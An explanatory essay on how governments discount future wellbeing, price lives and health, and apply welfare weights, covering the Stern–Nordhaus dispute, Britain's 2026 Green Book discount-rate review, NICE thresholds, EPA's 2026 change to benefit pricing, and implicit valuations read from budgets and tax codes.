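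The rate of pure time preference, δ, is entirely an ethical choice unless an analyst uses it for something else, such as the chance that humanity will have died out. If δ is 0.5 per cent a year, wellbeing 100 years from now counts for 61 per cent as much as the same wellbeing today, and at 1.5 per cent it counts for 23 per cent as much.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The review argued for large and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who had built one of the first climate-economy models, favoured modest cuts at first and steeper ones later. Much of the difference between their recommendations came from the discount rate.

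| | δ | μ | g | Discount rate | £1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4.7 million |

Stern thought it wrong to give people less weight because of when they are born. His 0.1 per cent stands for the yearly risk of extinction, and implies that humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving each century. Nordhaus chose his figures so that the total would match investors' return on capital. He argued that if ordinary investments return 5.5 per cent, a society that puts its money into a climate project returning 2 per cent leaves its descendants poorer than they could have been.

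When Nordhaus put Stern's values into his own model, the best carbon price rose about tenfold. He then kept δ near zero but raised μ until the discount rate matched market returns again, and the price fell back to roughly where it had started. So a person can refuse to discount later generations' welfare just because it comes later and still favour cutting emissions slowly, if she expects those generations to be much richer and gives much less weight to extra income for richer people.

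Nordhaus also tried to show what near-zero impatience implies. Suppose scientists find a flaw in the climate that will lower each year's consumption by 0.1 per cent, from 2200 onwards, forever. On Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up 56 per cent of a year's world consumption to fix it. The figure is so large because, with μ at 1, growth cancels out. Later people lose more pounds, but each pound counts for proportionately less, so only δ reduces the weight of later losses. With δ at 0.1 per cent, the years after 2200 together carry more than 800 times the weight of the present year, compared with less than four times at 1.5 per cent.

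The argument from market returns works only if the money reaches the people who are harmed. A government that declines to cut emissions seldom invests the savings for people living in 2126. Market returns also include a reward for risk, and they reflect the choices of living people who save mostly for themselves. Still, Nordhaus was right that a government should compare a climate project with other ways to help later generations, such as research or schools.

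### Is impatience defensible?

Ramsey called discounting later wellbeing "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination. Pain in 2126 will hurt as much as pain now. Few people would accept a rule that gave people's wellbeing less weight the farther they lived from the capital, and distance in time seems no more relevant than distance in space.

The main objection is that impartiality asks too much of the present. If investment keeps paying a steady return, and output depends only on how much capital people have built up, the objective function implies that

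share of income to save = (return − δ) ÷ (μ × return)

The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out in 2007 that, with a return of 4 per cent and Stern's values, people should save 97.5 per cent of their income, far more than any country does. The figure is an extreme because the calculation leaves out technical progress, which would make later people richer without any sacrifice now. But the demand for large sacrifices is still a real problem, since there may be a very large number of later people and each pound invested may help many of them.

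Raising either δ or μ reduces the demand. With μ at 2, the share falls to 49 per cent. The two have similar effects while growth continues but differ if it fails. A high μ gives later people less weight if they are richer and more if they turn out poor, whereas a high δ gives them less weight in either case. Someone worried that poor people now would be paying for rich people later should therefore adjust μ.

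Kenneth Arrow defended some impatience on different grounds in 1999. He thought morality lets people favour themselves and those close to them, so nobody owes strangers in the far future the same concern as her own children. Many people accept this in their private lives, but it is a poor argument for discounting by a fixed percentage each year. Although a parent may put her child ahead of a stranger, she has no similar reason to rank someone born in 2250 below someone born in 2200.

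A government might also say that it works for its present citizens, who are impatient. δ would then have to be measured, and *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a study of British practice, finds few good estimates of what people want for society rather than for themselves. Experts also disagree about δ. *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), a survey of about 200 experts by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, found that the most common answer was zero, the median 0.5 per cent and the average 1.1 per cent. The experts agreed more about the total discount rate. Their median answer was 2 per cent, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable.

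### Why uncertainty lowers the rate

Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that a government unsure which of two discount rates is right should average the present values they produce, rather than the rates. Suppose 1 per cent and 7 per cent are equally likely to be right. The table shows what a future £1 billion is worth today under each rate, and the single rate that would produce the average of those two values.

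| Years ahead | At 1% | At 7% | Average | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £905 million | £508 million | £707 million | 3.5% |
| 50 | £608 million | £34 million | £321 million | 2.3% |
| 100 | £370 million | £1.2 million | £185 million | 1.7% |
| 200 | £137 million | £1,300 | £68 million | 1.4% |

At 7 per cent, a benefit a century away is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all of the average comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 per cent. The longer the period, the closer the equivalent rate comes to the lowest one. At a single rate of 4 per cent, the benefit in 100 years would be valued at £20 million, about a ninth of the correct average.

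The equivalent rate falls for more distant benefits only if the world may settle into low growth and stay there. If a rate of 1 or 7 per cent were instead drawn at random every year, good and bad years would offset each other and the equivalent rate would stay at about 3.9 per cent however far ahead the benefit lay.

Christian Gollier raised a puzzle about the argument in 2004. An analyst could carry the cost forward and ask what the money would have earned by the time the benefit arrives, instead of bringing the benefit back to today. Over 100 years, £1 grows to £2.70 at 1 per cent and £868 at 7 per cent. The high rate dominates the average, so the equivalent rate is 6.3 per cent, and it rises with the time horizon. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman reconciled the two methods by accounting for how much a pound would be worth to people in each case. Money that arrives in a slow-growing world goes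 to poorer people, so it deserves more weight, and the equivalent rate then declines with the time horizon under both methods.

Weitzman's method still needs probabilities for the competing rates. It also treats an ethical disagreement as though it were ignorance of a fact. Averaging makes sense if nobody knows whether growth will be 1 or 2 per cent, since one figure will prove right. But if Stern and Nordhaus disagree about impatience, no later discovery will show which of them was right, and an average of their views is a compromise.

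### Britain's new rate

HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, publishes the Green Book, the manual departments use to assess spending proposals. Until autumn 2026, the Green Book set a discount rate of 3.5 per cent for the first thirty years. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), issued that February, builds this rate from the Ramsey formula plus 1 per cent for "catastrophic risk", meaning disruptions such as natural disasters that appraisals normally leave out, along with a small premium because most benefits rise and fall with national income. The rate was lower for later decades because of uncertainty about its parameters.

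The guidance also set a separate discount rate of 1.5 per cent for health effects, on the reasoning that an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. For any proposal lasting more than fifty years, analysts had to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. They reported the difference as an estimate of the wealth transferred from later generations to the present one because of impatience.

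By then regional leaders had complained for years that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east. HM Treasury commissioned Freeman and Groom to consider whether the 3.5 per cent discount rate undervalued the long-term benefits of large, transformative investments (*Green Book Review 2025*, 2026). They reported on 30 June 2026.

| Component | HM Treasury, February 2026 | Freeman and Groom, June 2026 |
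|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| How fast income loses value (μ) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption (g) | 2% | 1.5% |
| Allowance for rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Sum before project risk | 2.5% | 1.875%, rounded to 2% |
| Added for risk | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

The old growth figure was the average for 1949 to 1999, and Freeman and Groom consider it out of date. They raise μ because recent British evidence points to a value between 1 and 1.5, and because they want it to match the figure used for welfare weights, which compare people alive at the same time. The lower growth figure and the higher μ nearly cancel, so μ × g falls only from 2 to 1.875 per cent. Almost all of the cut in the headline rate comes from the new term for rare disasters. A small chance of a very deep recession gives people a reason to save as a precaution, which lowers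 the rate at which they should discount a safe benefit.

Freeman and Groom treat 1.875 per cent as approximate, since the formula simplifies a great deal. They compare it with a survey, the practice of other governments, and the yield on inflation-linked government bonds, which was slightly over 2 per cent in June 2026. They settle on 2 per cent.

They keep the extra 1 per cent for risk but change the reason for it. If it represented a yearly chance of catastrophe, a catastrophe would be more likely than not within a century, which is hard to defend. They instead justify it on the grounds that most public projects, such as a busy new railway, bring the most benefit when the country is already doing well. The figure for this is only about 0.5 per cent in their welfare models and 1.9 per cent based on financial markets, so 1 per cent is a judgement between the two.

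Some projects do the opposite and pay off when things go badly. If a pandemic cut consumption by 30 per cent, an extra pound would be worth about 1.6 times as much as before, with μ at 1.25. For pandemic preparation and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, Freeman and Groom therefore recommend subtracting 0.5 per cent instead of adding 1, and departments would need the Treasury's consent to do it. The effect over a century is much greater than that of the headline cut:

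| Rates | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £1 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 guidance | 3.5% | 3% | 2.5% | £51 million |
| The same without pure time preference | 3% | 2.57% | 2.14% | £77 million |
| Freeman and Groom, standard projects | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78 million |
| Freeman and Groom, protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | £339 million |

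The lower discount rates in later decades follow Weitzman's reasoning, but Freeman and Groom base them on new evidence. In British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, ordinary fluctuations in growth are too small and too brief to lower the rate much. The rate falls only if the economy might move into a long period of slower growth, which many of the people they surveyed expect. Freeman and Groom would stop using a standard rate beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in assumptions then dominate the result. For nuclear decommissioning and other very long projects, they want analysts to set out the effects on welfare directly.

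They would also end the separate health rate. Analysts would put a money value on health that rises as people get richer, then discount it like everything else. A value that grows by 2 per cent a year and is discounted at 3.5 per cent falls by about 1.5 per cent a year, as under the old rule. Analysts would treat nature the same way. As incomes rise and wild places become scarcer, people will pay more for what is left, so its price should rise. This partly answers the old complaint that discounting assumes later people will be richer in everything, when they may have more goods but fewer wild places. Where nothing can replace what is lost, as with an extinct species, the review recommends other methods, including calculating the value of keeping an option open.

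Its most doubtful recommendation is to drop sensitivity analysis, including the repeat calculation without pure time preference. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of welfare, and that analysts can show fairness between generations separately by listing the undiscounted effects year by year. A single rate does stop a department from picking whichever figure favours its project, but it also hides how much a decision depends on pure time preference. Under the February guidance, a scheme that costs £60 million now and brings £1 billion in 100 years failed at the standard rate and passed without pure time preference, so a minister could see that this assumption decided the result. At the recommended rates the scheme passes, and the undiscounted list would show her who gains and when, but not how much the result depends on the assumption.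 Relying on a single rate in this way is close to what Manski criticised as conventional certitude, and it is odd advice from experts who also warn that errors in the rate compound over time.

The Treasury published its formal response on 28 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). Chancellor John Healey confirmed the cut to 3 per cent in the Budget. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

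The cut in the discount rate will help some long-lived projects, though less than the change in present values might suggest. The Green Book has said since February 2026 that no single measure of social value is enough to judge a proposal, and that a scheme whose measured benefits fall short of its costs may still be worth the money.

### The United States goes back to 3 and 7 per cent

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, they had to calculate results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The 3 per cent rate came from the long-run yield on government bonds after inflation. The 7 per cent rate, meant for rules that mainly displace business investment, came from the average pre-tax return on private capital. Agencies could also calculate results at a rate below 3 per cent if a rule had important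 effects on later generations.

In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a default of 2 per cent and lower rates for the distant future. Most of the drop from 3 to 2 per cent came from using newer data on bond yields. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one.

The choice of discount rate can greatly change estimates of climate damage. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide at $120 with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, $190 with 2 per cent and $340 with 1.5 per cent. At 7 per cent, harm a century away has about one forty-fifth of the weight it has at 3 per cent.

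Reporting two results lets readers see whether the case for a rule depends on the rate. However, the American pair is a poor range for very long-term effects, because both rates are above the 2 per cent that most experts in the 2018 survey accepted. The 7 per cent rate also measures only what private investors give up when a rule takes their capital, including the reward they demand for risk. It is little help in judging what a benefit is worth to someone born in 2100.

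### Giving later generations a legal claim

Wales has tried to protect later generations by law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards, to set objectives that serve seven national goals, and to meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. A Future Generations Commissioner advises these bodies and can review their decisions, but cannot overrule them. The bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations, and the Auditor General for Wales checks how they apply the Act.

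A duty to consider the long term can protect things that nobody has priced. It also leaves unspecified how much weight long-term effects should get, so a council can consider them conscientiously and still favor short-term benefits.

Supporters of the Act often cite the M4 relief road, a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed it, and the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019. The case is weaker evidence of the Act's influence than it looks. A planning inspector had recommended the road after a long public inquiry that discussed the Act, so the Act did not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Drakeford cited the cost and the damage to protected wetlands, and he might have given the same reasons without the Act.

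The courts have not made the duty much stronger. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure proceed under the Act because she considered its duties too general for individuals to enforce. In a 2025 review, *No time to lose*, the Auditor General found that the Act had influenced how public bodies work but was not driving the system-wide change its designers intended. Short-term funding is one obstacle. A health board that learns its budget a year at a time will struggle to pay for prevention that saves money in twenty years, whatever its legal objectives.

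The Welsh law's effect on spending remains unknown because nobody has been able to compare Wales with an otherwise identical country that lacks the law. Similar institutions elsewhere have been easy to remove or weaken. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse five years later. Hungary set up an independent ombudsman for future generations in 2008, then reduced it to a deputy's post with fewer powers from 2012.

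## How do policies price lives and weigh one person against another?

Analysts use a discount rate to compare effects that arrive at different times. They also have to compare different kinds of effect, such as a death prevented and a dollar spent, and effects on people with very different incomes. For deaths and illness, governments use official prices based on what people give up for safety or health. Governments rarely adjust effects for people's incomes, although British guidance has a formula for doing so.

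### The price of a small risk

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by finding out what people will pay to make their own death slightly less likely:

value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in the chance of death

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives a simple example. If people will pay an average of $10 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, a town of 100,000 people would pay $1 million in total to prevent one death on average, though nobody could tell whose. The value of preventing one death is therefore $1 million. This does not mean that anyone would agree to die for $1 million, or that rescuers should abandon a trapped miner once the bill reaches that amount.

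Many American estimates of the value of a life come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike, except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,400 more. The implied value is $1,400 × 10,000, or $14 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so researchers use statistical methods to separate the effect of danger from that of education, experience and industry, but some errors remain. A roofer who underestimates his risk will accept too little extra pay for it, which lowers the estimate. If the job is also dirty and exhausting, some of the extra pay compensates for that, which raises it.

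Surveys can cover risks that wage data don't, such as risks to children, but the questions are hypothetical and tiny probabilities are hard to think about. People often offer only a little more for a much larger reduction in risk. If they would pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and $20 to remove one ten times as large, the implied value of a life falls from $1 million to $200,000, so the estimate depends on which risk the researcher asked about.

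The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department updates the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes, so the rise is not evidence that people now care more about safety. British transport appraisals use a little over £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure. The British value is based on surveys from the 1990s and includes lost output and medical costs. Incomes in the two countries don't differ by nearly as much, so much of the gap probably comes from the methods.

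American agencies generally use one figure for all ages. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a lower value for people over 65, and the outcry discouraged other agencies from doing the same. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a value of $26 million for each child, twice the adult figure. It withdrew this guidance in February 2026, noting in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four surveys, none about dangerous products, and that the value assigned to a person would halve at 18. The commission added that it could still give children priority as an explicit policy choice, without building the preference into the benefit estimate.

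### What should a year of health cost?

A uniform value for each death prevented treats saving a 90-year-old and saving a 9-year-old as equally good. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, instead counts how long people live and in what state of health. Analysts multiply each year by a quality score, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Four extra years at a score of 0.5 make two QALYs. They then compare a new treatment with the existing one:

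cost per QALY = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

If those four years cost an extra £60,000, the treatment costs £30,000 per QALY.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses this ratio to decide which medicines the health service in England should fund. Its standard limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for more than twenty years. On 1 December 2025 the government confirmed a new limit of £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE Committee Decisions and Reasoning Around Acceptable ICERs*. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result, up from about 70. It will not automatically reconsider medicines that it has already rejected on cost.

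The government's reasons were mainly commercial. Healthcare Management's *Government confirms changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds* reports that the aim was to improve conditions for drug companies in the UK. At about the same time, Britain reached an agreement with the United States to remove tariffs on medicines. *The £25,000 to £35,000 Answer*, from the critical newsletter occamresearch, argues that the increase came from those trade talks, not from any review of what the health service would have to give up. The drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, made its own case in *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, which stresses how long the threshold had stayed the same. Inflation had lowered its real value throughout that time.

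Inflation alone doesn't show that the old limit was too low. In a 2015 study, Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated that each extra £13,000 or so of health service spending produced one more QALY. If that is still roughly right and the budget is fixed, spending £35,000 to gain one QALY means losing about 2.7 elsewhere, among patients nobody can identify. The estimate is old and uncertain, and extra money from the Treasury would reduce the loss. But the Treasury's Green Book has valued a QALY at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices, based on what people are willing to pay. If both figures are right, they support a larger health budget more clearly than paying more for drugs out of the present one.

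The choice of threshold has also become more openly political. NICE describes a proposal to let the health secretary direct it on the threshold, and accepts that the elected government should decide how much to spend in a tax-funded service. Independent committees still judge each medicine.

NICE sets a higher limit for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few people. This is up to ten times the usual limit. Disabled people object that QALYs give less weight to extra years of their lives. If a permanent disability gives someone a quality score of 0.6, ten more years of her life count as six QALYs, while the same ten years for someone in full health count as ten.

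### What happens when deaths have no price?

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost industry $500 million and prevent 40 deaths. (These figures are invented, apart from the transport department's value.)

| Value of each death prevented | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million (US transport figure) | $568 million | +$68 million |
| $13 million | $520 million | +$20 million |
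| $10 million | $400 million | −$100 million |
| No price | None shown | −$500 million |

The rule breaks even at $12.5 million per death prevented. An official who has no set price for a life but knows the rule would prevent 40 deaths can work this out and decide whether $12.5 million is too much. She can't do this if the analysis reports only the tonnes of pollution removed.

EPA now reports air pollution in roughly that way. In January 2026 it stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the change appeared in a rule on gas turbines, part of a routine review that the law requires every eight years. The change affects far more than turbines, because for several decades most of the measured benefits of all federal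 regulation have come from reducing deaths from these two pollutants.

In its economic analysis of the turbine rule, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often published single figures, and had multiplied tonnes of pollution by a national average benefit per tonne, although a tonne does more harm near a city than in a desert. EPA also considers the effects of pollution less certain now that the air is cleaner, and wants to examine whether to treat exposure below the legal limits separately. It will report only emissions until it trusts its models.

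Manski has made a similar complaint about official forecasts, but his remedy was to publish a range. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, replies that EPA had been publishing ranges for decades, along with tests of how the results changed under different assumptions. Scientific reviews have repeatedly found that fine particles cause early deaths and have found no safe level, so there is little reason to value reductions below the legal limit at zero.

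EPA is also less strict about uncertainty in costs. It had no data on the cost of the equipment that smaller turbines would probably need, so it used the cost of a different technology and acknowledged that the result was likely too high. It assumed that companies would build two to four large turbines every five years under a looser limit. It still estimated that the rule would save companies $34 million to $87 million after costs, at a 3 per cent discount rate.

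The turbine rule probably has little effect on health. Nitrogen oxides are gases that help form both pollutants, and EPA's yearly estimates add up to between 765 tons less and 220 tons more of them over eight years than under the old standard. The precedent matters more. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that in February 2026 EPA repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants and claimed savings of $670 million, again without pricing the effects on health.

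In September EPA repealed limits on carbon emissions from power plants. Human Rights Watch's *US Revokes Limits on Power Plants’ Climate Pollution* (2026) reports that EPA gave a figure for the savings to business but none for the cost to public health. The Biden administration had expected the limits to prevent 1,200 deaths in 2035 alone. At the transport department's value for a life, that would be worth about $17 billion before discounting. EPA's June 2025 analysis of the proposed repeal had still counted thousands of early deaths, according to *Trump EPA Analysis* (2025) by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group.

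EPA's press secretary told reporters that "not monetizing" health effects is not the same as ignoring them. Richard Revesz, a professor of environmental law quoted in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), thinks health effects become easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure. Both can be right, since an official may read a paragraph about asthma carefully and still have no way to compare it with $670 million in costs.

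The EPA told Axios that it will resume pricing benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). Environmental groups and the oil and gas industry challenged the turbine rule in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule*, 2026). The environmental groups may find it hard to win if their only argument is that the agency left out the prices. Jeff Holmstead, a former senior EPA official quoted by his law firm, Bracewell (2026), says that neither the Clean Air Act nor any court decision requires the agency to price benefits, as long as it discusses them and explains its reasons.

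### Does a pound count the same for everyone?

Most cost-benefit analyses add up pounds or dollars without asking who receives them. A welfare weight adjusts for the fact that an extra pound usually matters more to a poor person:

welfare weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^elasticity

The elasticity is μ from the Ramsey formula for discount rates. If it is 1.3, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median, and about 0.4 times as much for someone on twice the median. Suppose a scheme gives £100 to each of 1,000 people on half the median income and takes £200 from each of 1,000 people on the median. The scheme shows a net loss of £100,000 without weights and a net gain of about £46,000 with them.

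The Treasury has used different elasticities for welfare weights and discount rates. Its guidance on welfare weights has used 1.3, based on a 2008 study by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell that compared people's incomes with their life satisfaction. Its discounting guidance of February 2026 used 1. On those figures, a pound counts for 41p if it goes to someone twice as rich as the median today, but for 50p if it goes to a typical person in a future where everyone is twice as rich, before any reduction for impatience.

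The usual justification for both formulas is that an extra pound adds less to the wellbeing of a richer person, and that doesn't depend on when she lives. There could still be reasons to treat the two cases differently, since voters may mind inequality among their neighbours more than inequality between generations. Using 1.3 in both formulas would have raised the old discount rate from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent, since growth was set at 2 per cent. At a constant rate, a benefit of £1 billion in 100 years would then count for £18 million today instead of £32 million. Raising the value to favour poor people now would therefore also give later generations less weight, if they turn out richer. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for discounting, which would nearly remove the difference between the two formulas' values.

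Departments often leave welfare weights out. They may not know who will gain in the end. For example, a new railway can help poor tenants for a year or two and then help their landlords raise the rent. Many economists also prefer to choose the projects with the largest unweighted gains and help poor people through taxes and benefits. These can reach poor people more directly, but the approach works only if the government makes the transfers.

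A uniform value of a statistical life already contains a welfare weight. If people's willingness to pay for safety is proportional to their income, someone on half the median income would pay half as much as someone on the median to avoid the same risk. Using the average value for her doubles the figure based on her own willingness to pay. An analyst who then applied a welfare weight of 2.5 would be counting her death as 2.5 times as bad as that of someone on the median income, which probably nobody intended.

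In the United States, the 2023 version of Circular A-4 also allowed agencies to publish an income-weighted analysis alongside the usual unweighted one. It suggested an elasticity of 1.4, which gives someone on half the median income a weight of about 2.6. Agencies had little time to try it, because the guidance applied to most final rules only from January 2025, the month it was withdrawn. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that the law requires peer review of such guidance, which the administration had not sought almost ten months later.

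The restored 2003 version still instructs agencies to describe separately who gains and who loses, but they no longer have an official method for including this in the total. Even an unweighted total depends on a judgement about income, because people who can afford to pay more for what they want have more influence on it.

### Should lives and money share a scale at all?

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that people value things in different ways, not just by different amounts. They use tools, respect colleagues and love their children, but willingness to pay is a good measure only of how they value the tools. A man who takes a dangerous job to feed his family is acting on his obligation to them, so his wage is poor evidence of what his life is worth to him or to anyone else.

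In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the lawyer Lisa Heinzerling made the more political argument that pricing lives and nature hides moral choices inside technical calculations, and that the results tend to leave out effects without a price. Pricing also ignores whether people accepted a risk or had it forced on them, so it treats a climber and a child living beside a smelter alike if they face the same chance of death.

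Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, replies that an agency's decision implies a price even if the agency refuses to set one. An agency that adopts the $500 million rule is paying $12.5 million for each death prevented, while one that rejects it because of the cost has treated preventing each death as worth less than that. He thinks officials should state the figure so that others can challenge it.

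This is a good argument for publishing the arithmetic, but it does not refute Anderson. The $12.5 million describes the result of the decision and may have played no part in the reasons for it. An agency can also spend more per life on smelter pollution than on climbers' safety without being inconsistent, if it thinks imposed risks are worse.

Sunstein's point is stronger where the risks are alike. If a road department spends $50 million to prevent one death at one junction but refuses to spend $2 million to prevent one at another, it could save 25 people instead of one by moving the money to junctions like the second. We can see the mistake without putting a price on life, because we are comparing lives with lives. That comparison doesn't help a government choose between safer junctions and a new library, though, and a common scale is most useful and most disputed for choices of that kind.

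American law sometimes tells officials not to weigh lives against money. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on common air pollutants. The limits must protect health with "an adequate margin of safety". In 2024 the agency lowered the limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The Trump administration later asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit, partly because the agency had not considered the cost to businesses. The court refused in June 2026, as AP (2026) reports.

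This approach prevents health from being traded away whenever compliance is expensive. The trade-off remains, however, because evidence suggests that some deaths occur even below 9 micrograms, and a limit of 8 would probably prevent more deaths but cost more. Someone still had to decide that 9 was low enough, and the law let them do so without putting a value on the remaining deaths.

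## What values can be read back from a budget?

An agency that refuses to put a price on life still leaves a record of what it paid for and what it turned down. Many people treat such records as evidence of a government's values. Joe Biden said in his 2008 campaign, "Show me your budget, and I will tell you what you value." In *A Step Toward the Common Good* (2009), the Christian magazine Sojourners says it started using the phrase "budgets are moral documents" when faced with a federal budget it considered disastrous. It called for a "values audit" of President Obama's proposed budget, asking who would benefit and what would happen to the poorest children.

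A writer in the Washington Examiner replies that a budget mostly sets spending levels for decisions already made, good or bad, and that a particular level has no obvious moral character when resources are finite. The argument about finite resources is poor, since governments have to rank purposes because resources are finite. The point about past decisions is better, because the US Congress votes each year on only about a quarter of federal spending. Most of the rest goes on pensions, health insurance and debt interest that earlier laws require.

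Politicians who leave an old law in place are also making a choice, but repealing a pension is so difficult that keeping it is weak evidence of what they would choose starting afresh. Changes in spending are usually better evidence than totals, though they can mislead too. If pension spending rises by 4 per cent because there are 4 per cent more pensioners, the increase doesn't show that politicians have become more generous.

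The philosopher Hazem Zohny defends a version of the moral claim in *Why Government Budgets are Exercises in Distributing Life and Death*. He cites a study suggesting that 1 per cent more health spending in England could have avoided about 300,000 deaths after the cuts that began in 2010. He admits that such figures are contestable, but argues that if they are right, the government decided, "knowingly or not", to let those people die. Whether ministers knew does not change the budget's consequences, but it matters a great deal for judging their values, because a minister who expected no extra deaths never weighed them against the money.

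Zohny also notes that Britain has an independent office to check a budget's economics but no equivalent body to uncover its ethical assumptions. Economists have developed several methods that could help uncover those assumptions.

### What a year of life costs

An implicit valuation is a value inferred from what a decision-maker funded or refused. The simplest kind needs only a division:

cost per life-year = net cost of a measure ÷ years of life it saves

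By Sunstein's reasoning, an agency that pays $50,000 per life-year implicitly values a year of life at that much or more.

The best-known collection of such figures is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and her colleagues. They gathered publicly available economic analyses of American measures, from medical treatments to pollution controls, that lower the chance of early death in a defined group of people. According to STERC's summary of the study, they identified about 1,200 documents and kept 229. The original analysts had used different methods, so Tengs's team adjusted the estimates to common definitions where they could.

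The 587 measures ranged from some that save more money than they cost to others that cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

The collection covers measures that analysts had studied, whether or not anyone adopted them, so it doesn't show that Americans cared nearly 150 times as much about a year of life lost to pollution as about one lost to disease. If the government rejected a proposal costing $10 billion per life-year, for example, that figure isn't evidence of extravagant spending.

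Tengs, John Graham and a team at Harvard then looked at what the country was actually spending on 185 of these measures. NCPA, an American free-market think tank, gives an example from that work. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, which comes to $5.4 million per year of life saved. Ackerman and Heinzerling, critics of pricing lives, objected that governments had never adopted many of the expensive environmental measures in the study.

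A measure in force may have a high cost per life-year saved for several reasons. A pollution rule may also prevent illness or protect rivers, but this method attributes the rule's whole cost to the deaths it prevents. The agency may be applying a law that forbids it to consider cost, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for common air pollutants. To treat the figure as the value officials place on a life-year, a researcher has to assume that they knew the figure, wanted only the life-years and were free to spend the money elsewhere.

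### Welfare weights in the tax code

Taxes provide more systematic data than safety measures, because one set of rules applies to people at every income. In the inverse-optimum method, economists assume that a government has chosen the best tax schedule it could, given the weight it gives to people at each income. They then calculate what those weights would have to be.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, did this for the United States with every income tax return from 2012 and published estimates of how people respond to taxes. The weight at each income is what it costs the government to make people there $1 better off:

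weight = $1 + revenue lost, or − revenue gained, because people change what they earn

A $1 tax cut for people with high incomes costs the government only about $0.65, because they earn more in response and pay tax on the extra. Adding $1 to the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get more of it. The government could therefore cut the credit by $1 and use the $1.15 it saves to fund a $1.77 tax cut for people with high incomes (1.15 ÷ 0.65). If it has deliberately chosen not to move money in either direction, it must value $1 for low-paid workers about as much as $1.77 for people with high incomes.

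This is a much smaller difference than official welfare weights imply. With the elasticity of 1.4 in the withdrawn American guidance of 2023, a dollar counts about 25 times as much for one person as for another with ten times the income. Perhaps Congress cares far less about inequality than the economists who wrote the guidance. But lawmakers may also have disagreed with Hendren about how people respond to taxes. If they thought high earners wouldn't change their behaviour, they would have expected a $1 tax cut for the rich to cost the full $1. The same tax code would then imply a ratio of only 1.15.

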